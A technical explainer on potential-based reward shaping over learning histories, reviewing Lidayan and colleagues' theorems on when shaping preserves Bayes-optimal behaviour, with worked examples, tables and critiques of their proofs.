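An algorithm does worse than the Bayes-optimal one when it chooses actions worth less than the best available. Lidayan and colleagues show that its total expected loss is the discounted sum of these shortfalls. A caterpillar that never leaves the weed loses 9 at every step, because eating there once and acting optimally afterwards is worth 21 + 0.95 × 600 = 591, while crawling to the bush is worth 600. The discounted losses add up to 9/(1 − 0.95) = 180, which is the difference between the optimal value of 600 and the 420 it gets by staying.

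Many common algorithms make this kind of mistake. Planning for everything an agent might learn is usually intractable, so Q-learning and policy-gradient methods look for the policy that seems best on current evidence, as if the evidence would never change. Lidayan and colleagues model them as "certainty-equivalent" algorithms. A certainty-equivalent caterpillar with the correct prior values staying on the weed at 420 and moving to the bush for good at 280, so it stays and never learns about the bush.

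Even if we placed this caterpillar on the bush, it would value the first bite at about 389 (0.1 × 150 + 0.95 × 394) instead of 637, because it would expect to return to the weed whatever it found. (Lidayan and colleagues print 369, but their formula gives 389.) Practical algorithms do take some random actions, which would eventually bring the caterpillar to the bush, but their value estimates would not direct it there.

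An untrained neural network's value estimates don't reflect that the squares near a visible goal are good or that the edge of an icy cliff is dangerous. Designers can't simply initialize the network with the values they choose, so they often express this knowledge as a shaping reward.

The division therefore helps a designer decide what a potential should measure. If the algorithm undervalues information, the potential should rise as the agent learns things relevant to the reward. If the algorithm misjudges the value of places, the potential should be higher in those it undervalues and lower in those it overvalues.

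### Defining the internal-state potential

An internal-state potential assigns a number φ(h) to every history. The shaping reward for the step that extends the history from h_{t−1} to h_t is

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}).

Lidayan and colleagues call such a shaping reward a BAMDP potential-based shaping function, or BAMPF. The history ends with the current state, so the potential can depend on where the agent is, on what it has learned, or on both. The potentials in the 1999 theorem are the special case that depends only on the current state. A potential can also depend on visit counts or on the step number, which the length of the history gives. The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, as they did for potentials over states.

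The ideal potential is again the optimal value, now V*(s, h). When the caterpillar is on the weed, this potential gives it a shaped reward of 21 + 0.95 × 600 − 600 = −9 for eating, and −5 + 0.95 × 637 − 600, or about 0, for crawling to the bush. A caterpillar that looked only one step ahead would therefore explore. In practice, designers need a substitute for V* that the training program can compute.

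#### Information gain as a fall in entropy

One substitute is the agent's certainty about its environment. Suppose that one of four doors is unlocked, and the agent considers all four equally likely. The entropy of its belief is

H = −Σ p log₂ p = 2 bits.

The agent learns from a sign on the wall that the unlocked door is one of the two on the left, which lowers the entropy to 1 bit. It then tries one of them. Whether or not that door opens, the agent now knows which one is unlocked, so the entropy falls to 0. An information-gain bonus rewards each drop in entropy, so the agent receives 1 for reading the sign and 1 for trying the door.

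Lidayan and colleagues point out that this bonus is already potential-based if γ = 1. The potential is φ(h) = −H. It rises from −2 to −1 to 0, and the two increases of 1 are the two rewards. If a surprising observation makes the agent less certain, the shaping reward is negative.

With γ = 0.99, the same potential gives 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01 for reading the sign and 1 for trying the door, a discounted total of 2. An agent that ignores the sign and the doors receives 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02 at every step, which also has a discounted total of 2. The plain bonus would give 1.99 to the first agent and nothing to the second, so an agent trained with it could give up almost 2 units of real reward to learn about doors it had no use for.

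Entropy is easy to compute for four doors, but according to *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025), computing it exactly is infeasible for general continuous distributions, and programs have to rely on computationally intensive sampling.

#### Novelty as a count of states

A simpler substitute is the number of distinct states visited, as in the earlier grid example. If γ is 0.99 and an agent has visited 10 cells, stepping into an eleventh gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89, and stepping into a familiar cell gives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. After 150 cells, a new one gives −0.51 and a familiar one −1.5. Both rewards are now negative, but the new cell's is still 0.99 higher. A designer who looked only at the sign might wrongly conclude that the shaping had begun to discourage exploration.

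Both substitutes measure how much the agent has learned, whether the news is good or bad. The count rises by 1 whether the agent finds an empty cell or the goal, whereas V* falls when the caterpillar finds an empty bush. The substitutes are useful only if knowing more usually helps the agent get more reward.

### How intrinsic rewards track value, and when they mislead

Lidayan and colleagues classify existing shaping rewards by the kind of value they signal. Some attract the agent to places it undervalues, and others steer it away from places it overvalues.

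| | No signal about places | Steers away from places | Attracts to places |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewards information** | Prediction error, visit counts, entropy bonus, skill discovery, information gain | Empowerment, information capture | Optimism bonus, unlocking a subtask |
| **Does not reward information** | | Surprise penalty, information cost, penalty for overextended joints | Closeness to a goal, reaching a subgoal, possession of a ball |

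Each of these rewards helps when the quantity it measures rises and falls with the value it stands for. Prediction error tracks information well if the environment is close to deterministic and most of what the agent could predict matters for the task. The noisy television violates the first condition. A bonus based on visit counts still works if the television has eight channels, because the agent soon sees them all and the bonus fades. Lidayan and colleagues propose a harder case in which the television has an infinite number of unique channels. The bonus never runs out because every channel is new, even though none of them is useful.

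Information gain gives an agent no reward for watching a channel it knows is random, because the agent has nothing more to learn from it. But it rewards irrelevant facts at the same rate as relevant ones. If a room next to the four doors contained ten switches, each equally likely to work or not, finding out which ones worked would earn 10 bits, five times as much as finding the unlocked door.

Entropy bonuses reward an agent for varying its actions, on the assumption that variety will help it learn more. If the bonus is too large, the agent behaves so randomly that it rarely reaches interesting states. A robot might even damage itself if the bonus for moving its joints in unusual ways exceeded the penalty for the damage. Skill discovery rewards an agent for learning skills that lead to distinct, predictable states. Whether those skills are useful depends on how the designer represents skills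 and states.

Rewards for closeness to a goal work by correcting the learner's low initial estimates for states near it, even though they provide no information if the agent can see the goal from the start. Points play a similar role in Pong, where they decide who wins. In a game where winning depends on something else, points can mislead the agent.

Surprise penalties suit domains where unpredictable situations tend to be dangerous, such as driving near erratic vehicles or using surgical techniques with variable results. The penalties let the agent retreat before it has an accident instead of learning from one. Lidayan and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that avoids Times Square because it is penalised for being surprised by the unpredictable advertisements there. They recommend penalising surprise only about things that could cause an accident, such as the positions of other vehicles.

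Empowerment is a less obvious case. It measures how much influence an agent has over its surroundings, as the mutual information between its action a and the next state s′:

I(s′; a | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′).

The first term is the variety of the agent's actions. The second is how uncertain we still are about which action it took after we see the result. Suppose an agent moves in one of four directions with equal probability. The first term is then 2 bits. In the middle of a room, every move leads somewhere different, so the second term is 0 and empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result, so empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If lava has engulfed the agent, no move has any effect, and empowerment is 0.

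Researchers had usually described empowerment as drawing agents to places where they have great influence, like the middle of a room. Lidayan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents threatened by lava or predators instead shut themselves in a small corner. The division into two terms explains both results. The first term encourages the agent to try different actions, including placing a barricade, and the second steers it away from states where it would lose control.

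Rewards for unlocking a subtask attract the agent toward both kinds of value. In the game Crafter, an agent gets a bonus the first time it collects wood, which it needs to make a pickaxe and eventually mine a diamond. After that first success, it has learned how to get wood and is one step closer to the diamond.

### Earlier potentials over beliefs

Two groups had already defined potentials over an agent's beliefs to help programs that plan only a few steps ahead. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013), Eck, Soh and colleagues studied partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent knows the rules of its environment but cannot see the full state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. The paper proposes potentials that average a state potential over the belief, measure the belief's certainty, or rank some beliefs above others.

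They tested the idea on RockSample, where an agent on a grid can inspect rocks of unknown quality. It receives a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for sampling a bad one and 10 for leaving the grid. A planner with a short horizon tends to leave at once, because that reward is certain. The researchers tried three potentials, which favoured certainty, closeness to a rock of uncertain quality, and staying until the agent was certain about the rocks. At the shortest horizons, all three increased the real reward. The one that favoured staying did much better than planning without shaping, and none ever did significantly worse. Lidayan and colleagues note that a later paper by the same group distinguishes domain-dependent from domain-independent potentials, a division similar to that between opportunity and information.

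Kim, Lim and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, applied potentials to BAMDPs themselves. Their agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. It keeps a belief b about these probabilities and updates it by counting the transitions it observes. Before each action, the agent searches a tree of possible futures, using potentials of the form φ(s, b). They proposed two:

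- **Sampled environments.** The program draws ten environments from the belief, computes the optimal value of each state in each environment, and averages these values, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the environments.
- **An optimistic environment.** The program adds a bonus of β/(1 + n) for every action that the agent has tried n times in a state, and uses the optimal values of the resulting environment.

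The caterpillar example shows a weakness of the first potential. A caterpillar that knew which environment it was in could expect 2845 or 420 on the weed, and 3000 or 394 on the bush, depending on the environment. Weighted by the prior, these average 662.5 for the weed and 654.6 for the bush. With these averages as potentials, the shaped reward is about −12 for eating the weed and about −46 for crawling to the bush, so a caterpillar that looked one step ahead would stay on the weed. The average assumes the caterpillar already knows about the bush, so it gives no credit for going there to find out.

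Taking the bite doesn't raise this potential on average either. It becomes 3000 with probability 0.1 and 394 with probability 0.9, which averages to the same 654.6 as before. The optimal value does rise on average, from 637 to 654.6, because knowing the answer saves a wasted bite. The optimal value is a convex function of the belief, while the weighted average is linear. *Information Particle Filter Tree Algorithm for Continuous POMDPs* (2020) substitutes information measures for the optimal value because they have a similar convex shape. Negative entropy, one such measure, rises from −0.47 to 0 whatever the caterpillar finds.

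Kim and colleagues did not set out to test this reasoning, but their results fit it. In a ten-by-ten grid, their agent earned an average total reward of 21.4 without shaping, 24.5 with sampled environments and 28.2 with the optimistic potential. In a maze of 264 states, the totals were 772, 786 and 937. The comparison favored the optimistic potential because the researchers chose the best of six values of β. The choice of prior also mattered. With a prior that expected each action to have few possible outcomes, the grid totals were 33.9, 36.1 and 36.3, and in the smallest of their five tasks shaping had almost no effect.

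Kim and colleagues also show how a planning program can accidentally cancel the effect of shaping. Their search keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each possible future. They prove that shifting both bounds by −φ, the amount by which shaping shifts optimal values, would make the search explore exactly the same futures as without shaping. They instead shift only the lower bounds by φ, and shift the initial upper bounds by a constant, the smallest potential. The potential then influences which futures the program examines, but for any given search tree the program still chooses the same action as it would without shaping.

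They justify using potentials in a BAMDP by observing that it is an MDP whose state includes beliefs. In their setting the agent already knows the reward function, so it learns nothing new about the environment from a reward. Lidayan and colleagues allow the rewards to be unknown as well. Each real reward then becomes part of the history and can change the agent's beliefs, so they prove separately that the theorem holds for BAMDPs.

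## The guarantee when a learning algorithm is being trained

A policy for a BAMDP, the decision problem whose state includes the history, is a learning algorithm, so a theorem about optimal BAMDP policies is about optimal learning algorithms. The theorem applies most directly to meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), in which a program called the meta-learner trains a learning algorithm over many environments. The meta-learner repeatedly draws an environment from the prior p(M), lets the learning algorithm act there for a whole lifetime, and then adjusts the algorithm's parameters to raise its expected return.

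The meta-learner is itself a reinforcement learner, so a designer can try to speed up its learning with shaping rewards. An entropy bonus, for example, might lead it to produce algorithms that try more actions. Lidayan and colleagues note that researchers have used meta-learning to learn shaping rewards but seldom used shaping to guide the meta-learner. Shaping could also lead the meta-learner to settle on an algorithm that collects the shaping reward but explores badly in each new environment.

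According to their main theorem, if the shaping reward has the form γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}), then any algorithm optimal for the shaped return is also Bayes-optimal for the real return, whatever the prior. If the shaping reward lacks this form, there is some BAMDP in which the algorithm optimal for the shaped return is not Bayes-optimal for the real return.

In this model, only the meta-learner receives the shaping reward. The learning algorithm observes the real rewards, which are the only rewards in the history. The shaping reward is a known function of the history, so the algorithm would learn nothing about its environment from observing it. Shaping therefore does not change the states or transitions of the BAMDP, and the meta-learner chooses from the same algorithms with or without it.

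### Why shaping shifts every algorithm equally

The proof of sufficiency uses the same cancellation as the 1999 proof. Over a lifetime of N steps, the cancellation leaves

shaped return = real return + γᴺφ(h_N) − φ(h₀).

The history h₀ contains only the starting state, which the algorithm does not choose, so if the boundary term γᴺφ(h_N) shrinks to zero as the lifetime grows, shaping lowers every algorithm's expected return by the same amount. Suppose the caterpillar's initial history has a potential of 50. Shaping then lowers the return from 600 to 550 for the algorithm that tries the bush and from 420 to 370 for the one that stays on the weed, so the difference between them is still 180.

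This argument holds even though histories contain real rewards, because whatever h_t records, φ(h_t) has the same value when the agent gains it on reaching h_t and when it loses it on leaving.

### Any shaping reward can be written as a potential difference

The definition of an internal-state potential allows φ to be any real-valued function of the history, and this turns out to be too permissive. The following argument is a deduction from the definition, not a result that Lidayan and colleagues state. Take any shaping reward F, set φ(h₀) = 0, and define the other potentials one step at a time:

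φ(h_t) = (F(h_t) + φ(h_{t−1}))/γ.

Multiplying by γ and rearranging gives F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}), which is the required form. The rule gives each history only one potential, because each history has only one predecessor, the same history without its last step. This method fails for potentials over the environment's state, since an agent can reach a state by several routes that may each require a different potential there.

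So even the curiosity bonus for watching the noisy television is a potential difference in this sense. With eight channels, each press of the button earns log 8, about 2.08. At γ = 0.99, the rule gives these values to an agent that keeps pressing:

| Presses | Potential | Boundary term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 360 | 132 |
| 1000 | about 4.8 million | 208 |

The intermediate potentials cancel, but the last one has grown so fast that the boundary term equals the whole discounted bonus collected so far. Starting from a different potential doesn't help. If φ(h₀) is −208, the potential stays at −208 for an agent that presses forever, but grows in size by a factor of 1/0.99 at every step for an agent that never presses. The boundary terms then differ by 208 in the long run, and the television is as attractive as before.

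The protection therefore depends on the boundary term vanishing, which the form of the reward alone does not ensure. In their appendix, Lidayan and colleagues pair each +γᵗφ(h_t) in the infinite sum with the matching −γᵗφ(h_t) and conclude that the total is −φ(h₀). This regrouping is valid only if γᴺφ(h_N) tends to zero, a condition that appears in neither the definition nor the proof. The 2025 conference version of their paper contains the same proof. Bahrpeyma also records, in a table of the assumptions behind each theorem, that this one has no separate terminal condition.

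As with potentials over ordinary states, a bounded potential meets this condition when γ is below 1. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that a bounded reward function has a bounded potential exactly when any two endless paths from the same state earn the same discounted total. Their states can be any set, so the result also applies when each state is a history. The television's bonus has no bounded potential, because pressing forever earns 208 and never pressing earns nothing.

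A bounded potential is sufficient, but one that grows slowly also works. For example, the count of distinct states visited rises by at most 1 per step, so the boundary term after N steps is at most Nγᴺ. At γ = 0.99, this bound is about 37 after 100 steps and 0.04 after 1000.

A similar conversion for ordinary MDPs can change the optimal policy, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts. Harutyunyan and colleagues found in 2015 how to turn any reward function into a potential-based one, using potentials that depend on the state, the action and the time. Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the flaw in 2022.

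Lidayan and colleagues recommend using the quantity that a bonus measures as the potential φ, which produces a new shaping reward. For example, a bonus equal to the number of states visited becomes a reward based on the discounted change in that number. If the quantity is bounded above and below, so is the potential, and the sufficiency proof applies. Rewriting the original bonus as a potential difference would change only the notation, and the agent would still receive the same rewards.

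### Why the necessity proof is harder

Under the permissive definition, every shaping reward is potential-based, so the necessity half of the theorem is trivially true. It becomes a substantive claim if we require potentials to be bounded, and the proof by Lidayan and colleagues fits this reading. Given a bounded shaping reward F, they construct the only bounded potential it could have. They suppose that after any history h the agent repeats an action a forever, each time receiving a real reward of 0 and arriving in a state s_a. They set φ(h) to minus the discounted sum of the shaping rewards along this continuation. If F has a bounded potential, that sum equals minus the potential at h, so the formula recovers it.

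If F has no such potential, then at some step it differs from γφ(next) − φ(current) by an amount Δ. Suppose this happens when the agent takes action a′ in state s₁, receives a real reward r′ and arrives in s₂. Lidayan and colleagues build an environment that starts in s₁ and offers two choices:

- Action a gives a real reward of r′ + Δ/2 and leads to s_a.
- Action a′ gives a real reward of r′ and leads to s₂.

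After this choice, the agent can only repeat a, with no further real reward. If Δ is positive, a earns Δ/2 more real return than a′. According to the proof, the shaping rewards add Δ more to the value of a′ than to that of a, so a′ becomes better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the two actions swap roles.

The history records the real rewards, which causes a problem. The potential of the starting history is based on action a giving a real reward of 0, but in this environment it gives r′ + Δ/2. If F depends on the recorded rewards, the agent may collect shaping rewards that differ from those in the formula. The 1999 proof avoided this problem because its shaping reward depended only on the state, the action and the next state, so a counterexample could use any real rewards without changing the shaping reward.

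The problem occurs even with a simple shaping reward F that equals the real reward the agent has just received. The shaped return is then twice the real return, so shaping never changes which algorithm is best. Yet F has no bounded potential, because different algorithms collect different totals. In the proof's construction, every potential is 0 because the imagined continuation gives no rewards. If r′ is 1, then F is also 1 for action a′, so Δ is 1 and the environment gives 1.5 for a and 1 for a′. The shaped values in the proof are 1.5 for a and 2 for a′, which would mean that shaping reverses the preference. But the proof omits the shaping reward of 1.5 for taking a, which raises its shaped value to 3 and keeps it the better action.

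Lidayan and colleagues do not discuss this counterexample. It means the necessity claim needs at least an exception for rescaling the real reward. Bahrpeyma includes such an exception when stating the 1999 theorem. The claim is safer for shaping rewards that, like novelty counts, do not depend on the real rewards in the history, because the formula then gives the right total for action a.

Even for those, the construction covers only a mismatch at the first step, because the environment starts in s₁ with nothing else in the history. For instance, it does not cover a bonus that depends only on the agent's second choice. Jenner and colleagues prove a more general converse for ordinary states, but they assume that whenever two different states can follow the current one, two different actions could lead to them. This assumption fails for histories, because two outcomes of the same action are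 different histories that both record that action, so no other action could lead to either.

These gaps matter less to a designer than the missing bound, because the safety of a potential-based reward depends on the sufficiency half. The necessity half is a warning about other rewards.

### Algorithms that fall short of the optimum

Lidayan and colleagues state as a corollary that shaping does not change how far a suboptimal learning algorithm falls short of the best possible return, provided the boundary term vanishes. The same is true of potentials over states.

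Their other corollary deals with algorithms that look only a limited distance ahead. Call an algorithm k-step optimal if it maximises the expected return up to step k and ignores everything later. The potentials then no longer cancel completely, because the boundary term at step k is part of what the algorithm maximises. Let φmax be the largest size of any potential and Rmax the largest size of any real reward. The k-step optimal algorithm for the shaped return loses at most

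2γᵏ(φmax + Rmax·γ/(1 − γ))

in real return compared with the Bayes-optimal algorithm.

The bound has two parts. At step k, the boundary term lies between −γᵏφmax and +γᵏφmax. Shaping can therefore make an algorithm look better than a rival by at most 2γᵏφmax, and it can't reverse a larger difference in real return. Ignoring the real rewards after step k accounts for the rest. Their discounted sum is at most γᵏ⁺¹Rmax/(1 − γ) in size, and the algorithm may end up at the bad extreme when the good one was available, so the possible loss is twice that. (The printed proof is off by one step in the boundary term, but the correct term is smaller, so the bound still holds.)

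With γ = 0.99, potentials of at most 10 and real rewards of at most 1, the bound falls as the algorithm looks further ahead:

| Steps k | Loss due to potentials | Loss due to ignored rewards | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3 | 72.5 | about 80 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 1.3 | about 1.4 |
| 1000 | 0.0009 | 0.0085 | about 0.01 |

Real returns in this example lie between −100 and 100, so no algorithm can lose more than 200. A bound of 80 is therefore weak, while a bound of 0.01 allows only a loss that is negligible for most purposes. Most of the possible loss comes from short-sightedness, which would exist without shaping. If the potentials could reach 1000 instead of 10, the bound at 100 steps would be about 800, which is too large to guarantee anything.

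Lidayan and colleagues also consider learners that cannot distinguish returns less than some amount d apart. Shaping stops affecting such a learner's behaviour once 2γᵏφmax is below d, where k is the number of steps the learner looks ahead. With potentials of at most 10 and d = 0.1, k must be at least 528.

### Ten pulls on two arms

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on a problem with a much shorter horizon, which Jane Wang and colleagues had introduced in 2016. In each task, the agent faces a slot machine with two arms. One arm, chosen at random, pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent gets a new machine after ten pulls. The agent is a recurrent neural network that observes which arm it last pulled, whether that arm paid out and how many pulls remain. The meta-learner is A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with a discount factor of 0.8.

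Without shaping, the meta-learner at first produced agents that switched arms too readily. The researchers therefore chose a potential equal to the number of times the agent has pulled the first arm that paid out, which favours staying with that arm. They ran the training with ten random seeds in each of three conditions and measured regret, the expected payout lost by not pulling the better arm. Over ten pulls, regret is 0 for an agent that always pulls the better arm and 4 for one that chooses at random.

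| Shaping reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Gradually learned to try fewer arms |
| Potential-based, from the pull count | Reached low regret sooner and still converged to an optimal strategy |
| The pull count itself | Stayed too long with the first arm to pay out and never reached the optimal regret |

The agent can fail in the last condition because the bonus is so large. An agent that picks its first arm at random has a 5% chance of picking the poor arm and getting a payout from it. If it stays with that arm, the count rises from 1 to 10, and the bonus rises with it. From the second pull onwards, staying has an expected shaped return of about 20.4, including real payouts, while moving permanently to the better arm has an expected shaped return of about 8.2. Staying still has the higher expected shaped return even after later failures have made it clear that the arm is poor. Over the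 nine remaining pulls, staying yields 7.2 fewer expected payouts than moving.

With the potential-based version, pulling the first winner again earns a shaping reward 0.8 higher than pulling the other arm, so the meta-learner still gets an early push towards agents that stay with a winning arm. But the discounted shaping rewards from the second pull onwards add up to −1 whichever arms the agent pulls, so which strategy is best depends only on the real payouts.

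The results agree with the theorem, but the task is an easy test of exploration. One arm always gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so pulling either arm is equally informative about which is which. An agent therefore never has to give up expected reward to learn, and the best strategy is to pull whichever arm the evidence favours. This strategy's expected regret is about 0.62, mostly from the first pull, which is a guess. The experiment shows that the potential did not distort the final strategy, but it does not test whether a potential can help a meta-learner discover exploration that reduces reward at first.

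The total of −1 depends on how the researchers treated the end of the task. After ten pulls the discount weight is still 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so an agent that had pulled the winning arm every time would keep a boundary term of about 1.07. That is more than a quarter of the discounted payout from always pulling the better arm, which is about 4.02. The researchers followed Grześ and set the potential to zero after the last pull. For the agent that wins on its first pull and never switches, the shaping rewards run as follows:

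0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8, −9.

The final −9 looks severe, but its discounted value is about −1.21, which exactly cancels the discounted sum of the previous nine.

Lidayan and colleagues also give an intuitive reason for the zero. After the tenth pull the agent can collect no more rewards, so its final history has no value, however much it has learned about the two arms. The next machine has freshly assigned probabilities, so knowledge of the old one is useless. But if an agent returns to the same environment for another episode, what it learned in the last one can still help it.

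## The guarantee for ordinary training

Most reinforcement learning involves no meta-learner. A designer chooses an algorithm such as PPO and uses it to train a single policy in one environment over many episodes, to maximise the policy's return within an episode. The agent itself receives the shaping reward. The theorem for meta-RL does not cover this case because it compares the returns of whole learning algorithms over their lifetimes.

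In the noisy television example, suppose the potential is the agent's latest prediction error, which is 5 in front of the television and 0 everywhere else. Reaching the goal gives a real reward of 1. Each episode lasts ten steps, enough to reach the television or the goal but not both. With γ = 0.99, ending at the television adds a boundary term of 0.99¹⁰ × 5, or about 4.5, to the return, while ending at the goal gives a return of at most 1. Ending at the television therefore gives the higher return in every episode, however long training continues.

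The potential of 5 should cancel when the agent leaves the television, but the episode ends first. Depending on how it handles the reset, the program either drops the matching −5 or applies it to the first step of the next episode, where it lowers every policy's return by the same amount. A learning algorithm judged over its whole lifetime would receive both the gain and the loss. Lidayan and colleagues therefore consider prediction error an acceptable potential in meta-RL but not in ordinary training.

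This is the same weakness as in the two-exit room example, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also traces it to the boundary term. Practical algorithms can't run endless episodes, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out, so some bias of this kind is always possible.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, so that an agent gains no extra reward by ending at the television. This rule already applies to potentials over states, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates it. The protection is exact and applies from the first episode.

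Setting the final potential to zero also has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task whose only reward is at the goal. In that task, a final potential of zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, whether the agent came within one step of it or never left the start. A learner that scores whole episodes gets no guidance from the shaping until its first success. A learner that updates its estimates after every step can still benefit, because it receives the early rewards before the last step cancels them.

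Lidayan and colleagues object to using this remedy with potentials that measure information, because what an agent observes in one episode remains useful in the next. If the potential is the number of cells visited and an agent starts an episode having already visited 100, its total shaping reward for that episode is −100 whether it discovers five more cells or none.

Their alternative leaves the final potential as it is but restricts how the potential can change. It must stay between fixed limits and never fall during training, whatever the agent does. A policy can then gain from the boundary term only by raising the potential above its level at the start of the episode, which the upper limit eventually prevents.

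More precisely, their Theorem 4.3 shows that for every ε > 0 there is a training step H such that, at every later step, a policy that maximises the shaped return has an expected real return less than ε below the best possible.

### Why the advantage runs out

Take an episode of N steps that begins with history h_t. Let π′ be a policy that maximises the shaped return and π\* one that maximises the real return. Write G(π) for a policy's expected real return in the episode and L(π) for the expected potential at the end. After cancellation, the shaped return of any policy is

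G(π) + γᴺL(π) − φ(h_t).

Both policies start from the same history, so φ(h_t) is the same for both. Since π′ has at least as high a shaped return as π\*,

G(π′) ≥ G(π\*) − γᴺ(L(π′) − L(π\*)).

The real return that π′ gives up is therefore at most γᴺ times the difference between the two final potentials. Two facts limit this difference:

- The potential never falls, so L(π\*) is at least φ(h_t).
- A bounded sequence that never falls must converge. After some step H, the potential has less than ε left to rise, so L(π′) is less than φ(h_t) + ε.

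The difference is less than ε, and γᴺ is at most 1, so π′ loses less than ε. If the potential is 97 and will never exceed 97.2, a shaped-optimal policy in a 50-step episode with γ = 0.99 loses at most 0.605 × 0.2, or about 0.12.

The second fact is about the history the algorithm produces, so the argument works only if the algorithm is running π′. Suppose an agent never leaves the left half of a maze, and its count of visited cells settles at 50. A policy that explored the right half could raise the count considerably and might have the highest shaped return while missing the goal. The count has converged only because the agent never tries that policy. Lidayan and colleagues state the theorem for any policy that maximises the shaped return, but their proof covers only a policy that the algorithm has adopted.

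The proof also replaces the potential that a run actually reaches with an average over the episode's possible outcomes. Lidayan and colleagues do not justify this step, but it holds with probability 1 by a standard result on the convergence of conditional expectations.

### How much the theorem promises

The theorem allows a shortfall, but ε can be as small as we like, so the shortfall tends to zero as training continues. If the second-best policy is worse than the best by 0.9, shaping cannot make it win once the potential has less than 0.9 left to rise. A potential that takes only whole-number values, such as a count of cells, must eventually stop rising. From then on, shaping adds the same amount to every policy the algorithm adopts, provided all episodes have the same length.

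Bahrpeyma classifies the result as eventual approximate optimality and ranks it below theorems that prove exact preservation or convergence to the exact solution. That ranking is reasonable for a designer who has to stop training at a particular step, because this result does not give the size of H.

We can limit how often the potential misleads the agent, but not when it does. A potential that stays between 0 and 100 can rise by 0.5 or more in at most 200 episodes, because 200 such rises would use up the range. But the last rise might come after a million episodes without one, when the agent stumbles into a hidden room. So when the potential stops rising, we can't conclude that H has passed unless the potential has reached a known maximum. Multiplying the potential by 10 would raise the limit from 200 episodes to 2000.

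Before H, the shaping reward can outweigh the real one. An agent that discovers ten new cells in a 50-step episode gains about 6 from the boundary term, much more than a goal worth 1. The policy with the highest shaped return then explores and ignores the goal. Designers may want this early in training, but a policy saved at that stage could be poor.

The theorem also applies only to a policy that maximises the shaped return, and deep reinforcement learning often does not find one. The same inequality implies that a policy whose shaped return is δ below the maximum loses less than δ + ε in real return. The theorem does not limit δ, which depends on how well the algorithm learns.

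### Potentials that never fall

Both restrictions are necessary. The agent's error in predicting the television is bounded, but it falls whenever the agent looks away, so the agent can raise it again in every episode. A count of distinct observations never falls, but it can grow without limit if the television has infinitely many channels. An agent that watches 50 new channels in each 50-step episode gains about 30 from the boundary term every time.

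Lidayan and colleagues give information gain as a natural example of the permitted class, with the agent's certainty as the potential. This needs correcting, because an agent can become less certain as it learns. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to environment A and 0.1 to environment B, so its belief has an entropy of 0.47 bits. It then observes something that happens 10% of the time in A and 90% of the time in B. By Bayes' rule, the two environments are now equally likely, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. The entropy has risen to 1 bit, so a potential equal to minus the entropy has fallen from −0.47 to −1.

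This can distort the agent's behaviour if it is really in B. In B, 90% of such observations lower the potential by 0.53 and the other 10% raise it by 0.37, for an average fall of 0.44. An agent that avoids looking ends the episode with a higher potential, so it may give up some real reward to stay confident in a false belief. The proof rules this out by assuming that the optimal policy cannot lower the potential.

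The solution is to set the potential to minus the lowest entropy the agent has reached so far. Looking can no longer lower the potential, which stays at −0.47 after the surprise and rises only when the entropy drops below 0.47 bits. The agent receives no credit for recovering from 1 bit to 0.47, even though it may learn a great deal on the way.

### Episodes of different lengths

The proof uses the same γᴺ for both policies, so it assumes all episodes are equally long. If episode lengths differ, even a potential that has stopped changing can affect which policy is best. For example, if φ is 100 and γ is 0.99, the shaping reward at every step is 99 − 100 = −1. The discounted total is about −39 over 50 steps and −87 over 200.

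Like any constant penalty per step, this favours policies that finish early. For example, a robot might receive a real reward of 0.5 for each step it stays upright, in a task where a fall ends the episode. With the shaping reward, each further step gives a total of −0.5, so the robot does best to fall over immediately. A potential of −100 would instead add 1 per step, encouraging the agent to put off reaching a goal.

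Lidayan and colleagues deal with this by adding the missing shaping rewards to the last step, as if the history had stayed unchanged until the time limit. The program does this by multiplying the last potential by γ raised to the number of steps remaining. If an episode with a 200-step limit ends after 50 steps, the factor is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 0.22, and the last potential becomes 22 instead of 100. The total is then −87, the same as for a full episode.

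This correction requires a known time limit. As the limit grows, the factor approaches zero, so for episodes that end early, the rule sets the final potential close to zero. A designer who knows the potential's highest value could also subtract it from the potential throughout. A count that runs from 0 to 100 would then run from −100 to 0, and its effect on the choice of episode length would disappear once the agent had visited everything.

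### A hundred levers

Lidayan and colleagues first tried such a potential in a task with a single state and 100 levers. One lever gives a reward of 10 and the others give none. The learner was DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and γ was 0.9. DQN chose at random for 20 steps, and the share of random choices then fell steadily to 5% over the next 100. This schedule gives about 72 random pulls in the first 120 steps, so random choice alone has only about an even chance of finding the rewarded lever.

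The researchers compared three conditions, with 32 random seeds for each:

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Tried fewer levers on average than with the potential |
| Potential-based, from the number of distinct levers tried | Tried more levers and converged to pulling the right one at every step |
| Ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls | Kept switching between the right lever and others |

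As with the count of visited cells, the shaping reward is always higher for a new lever than for a familiar one, here by 0.9. Once the agent has tried all 100 levers, the shaping reward for every pull is −10. This cancels the real reward for the right lever, but pulling a wrong lever still earns 10 less.

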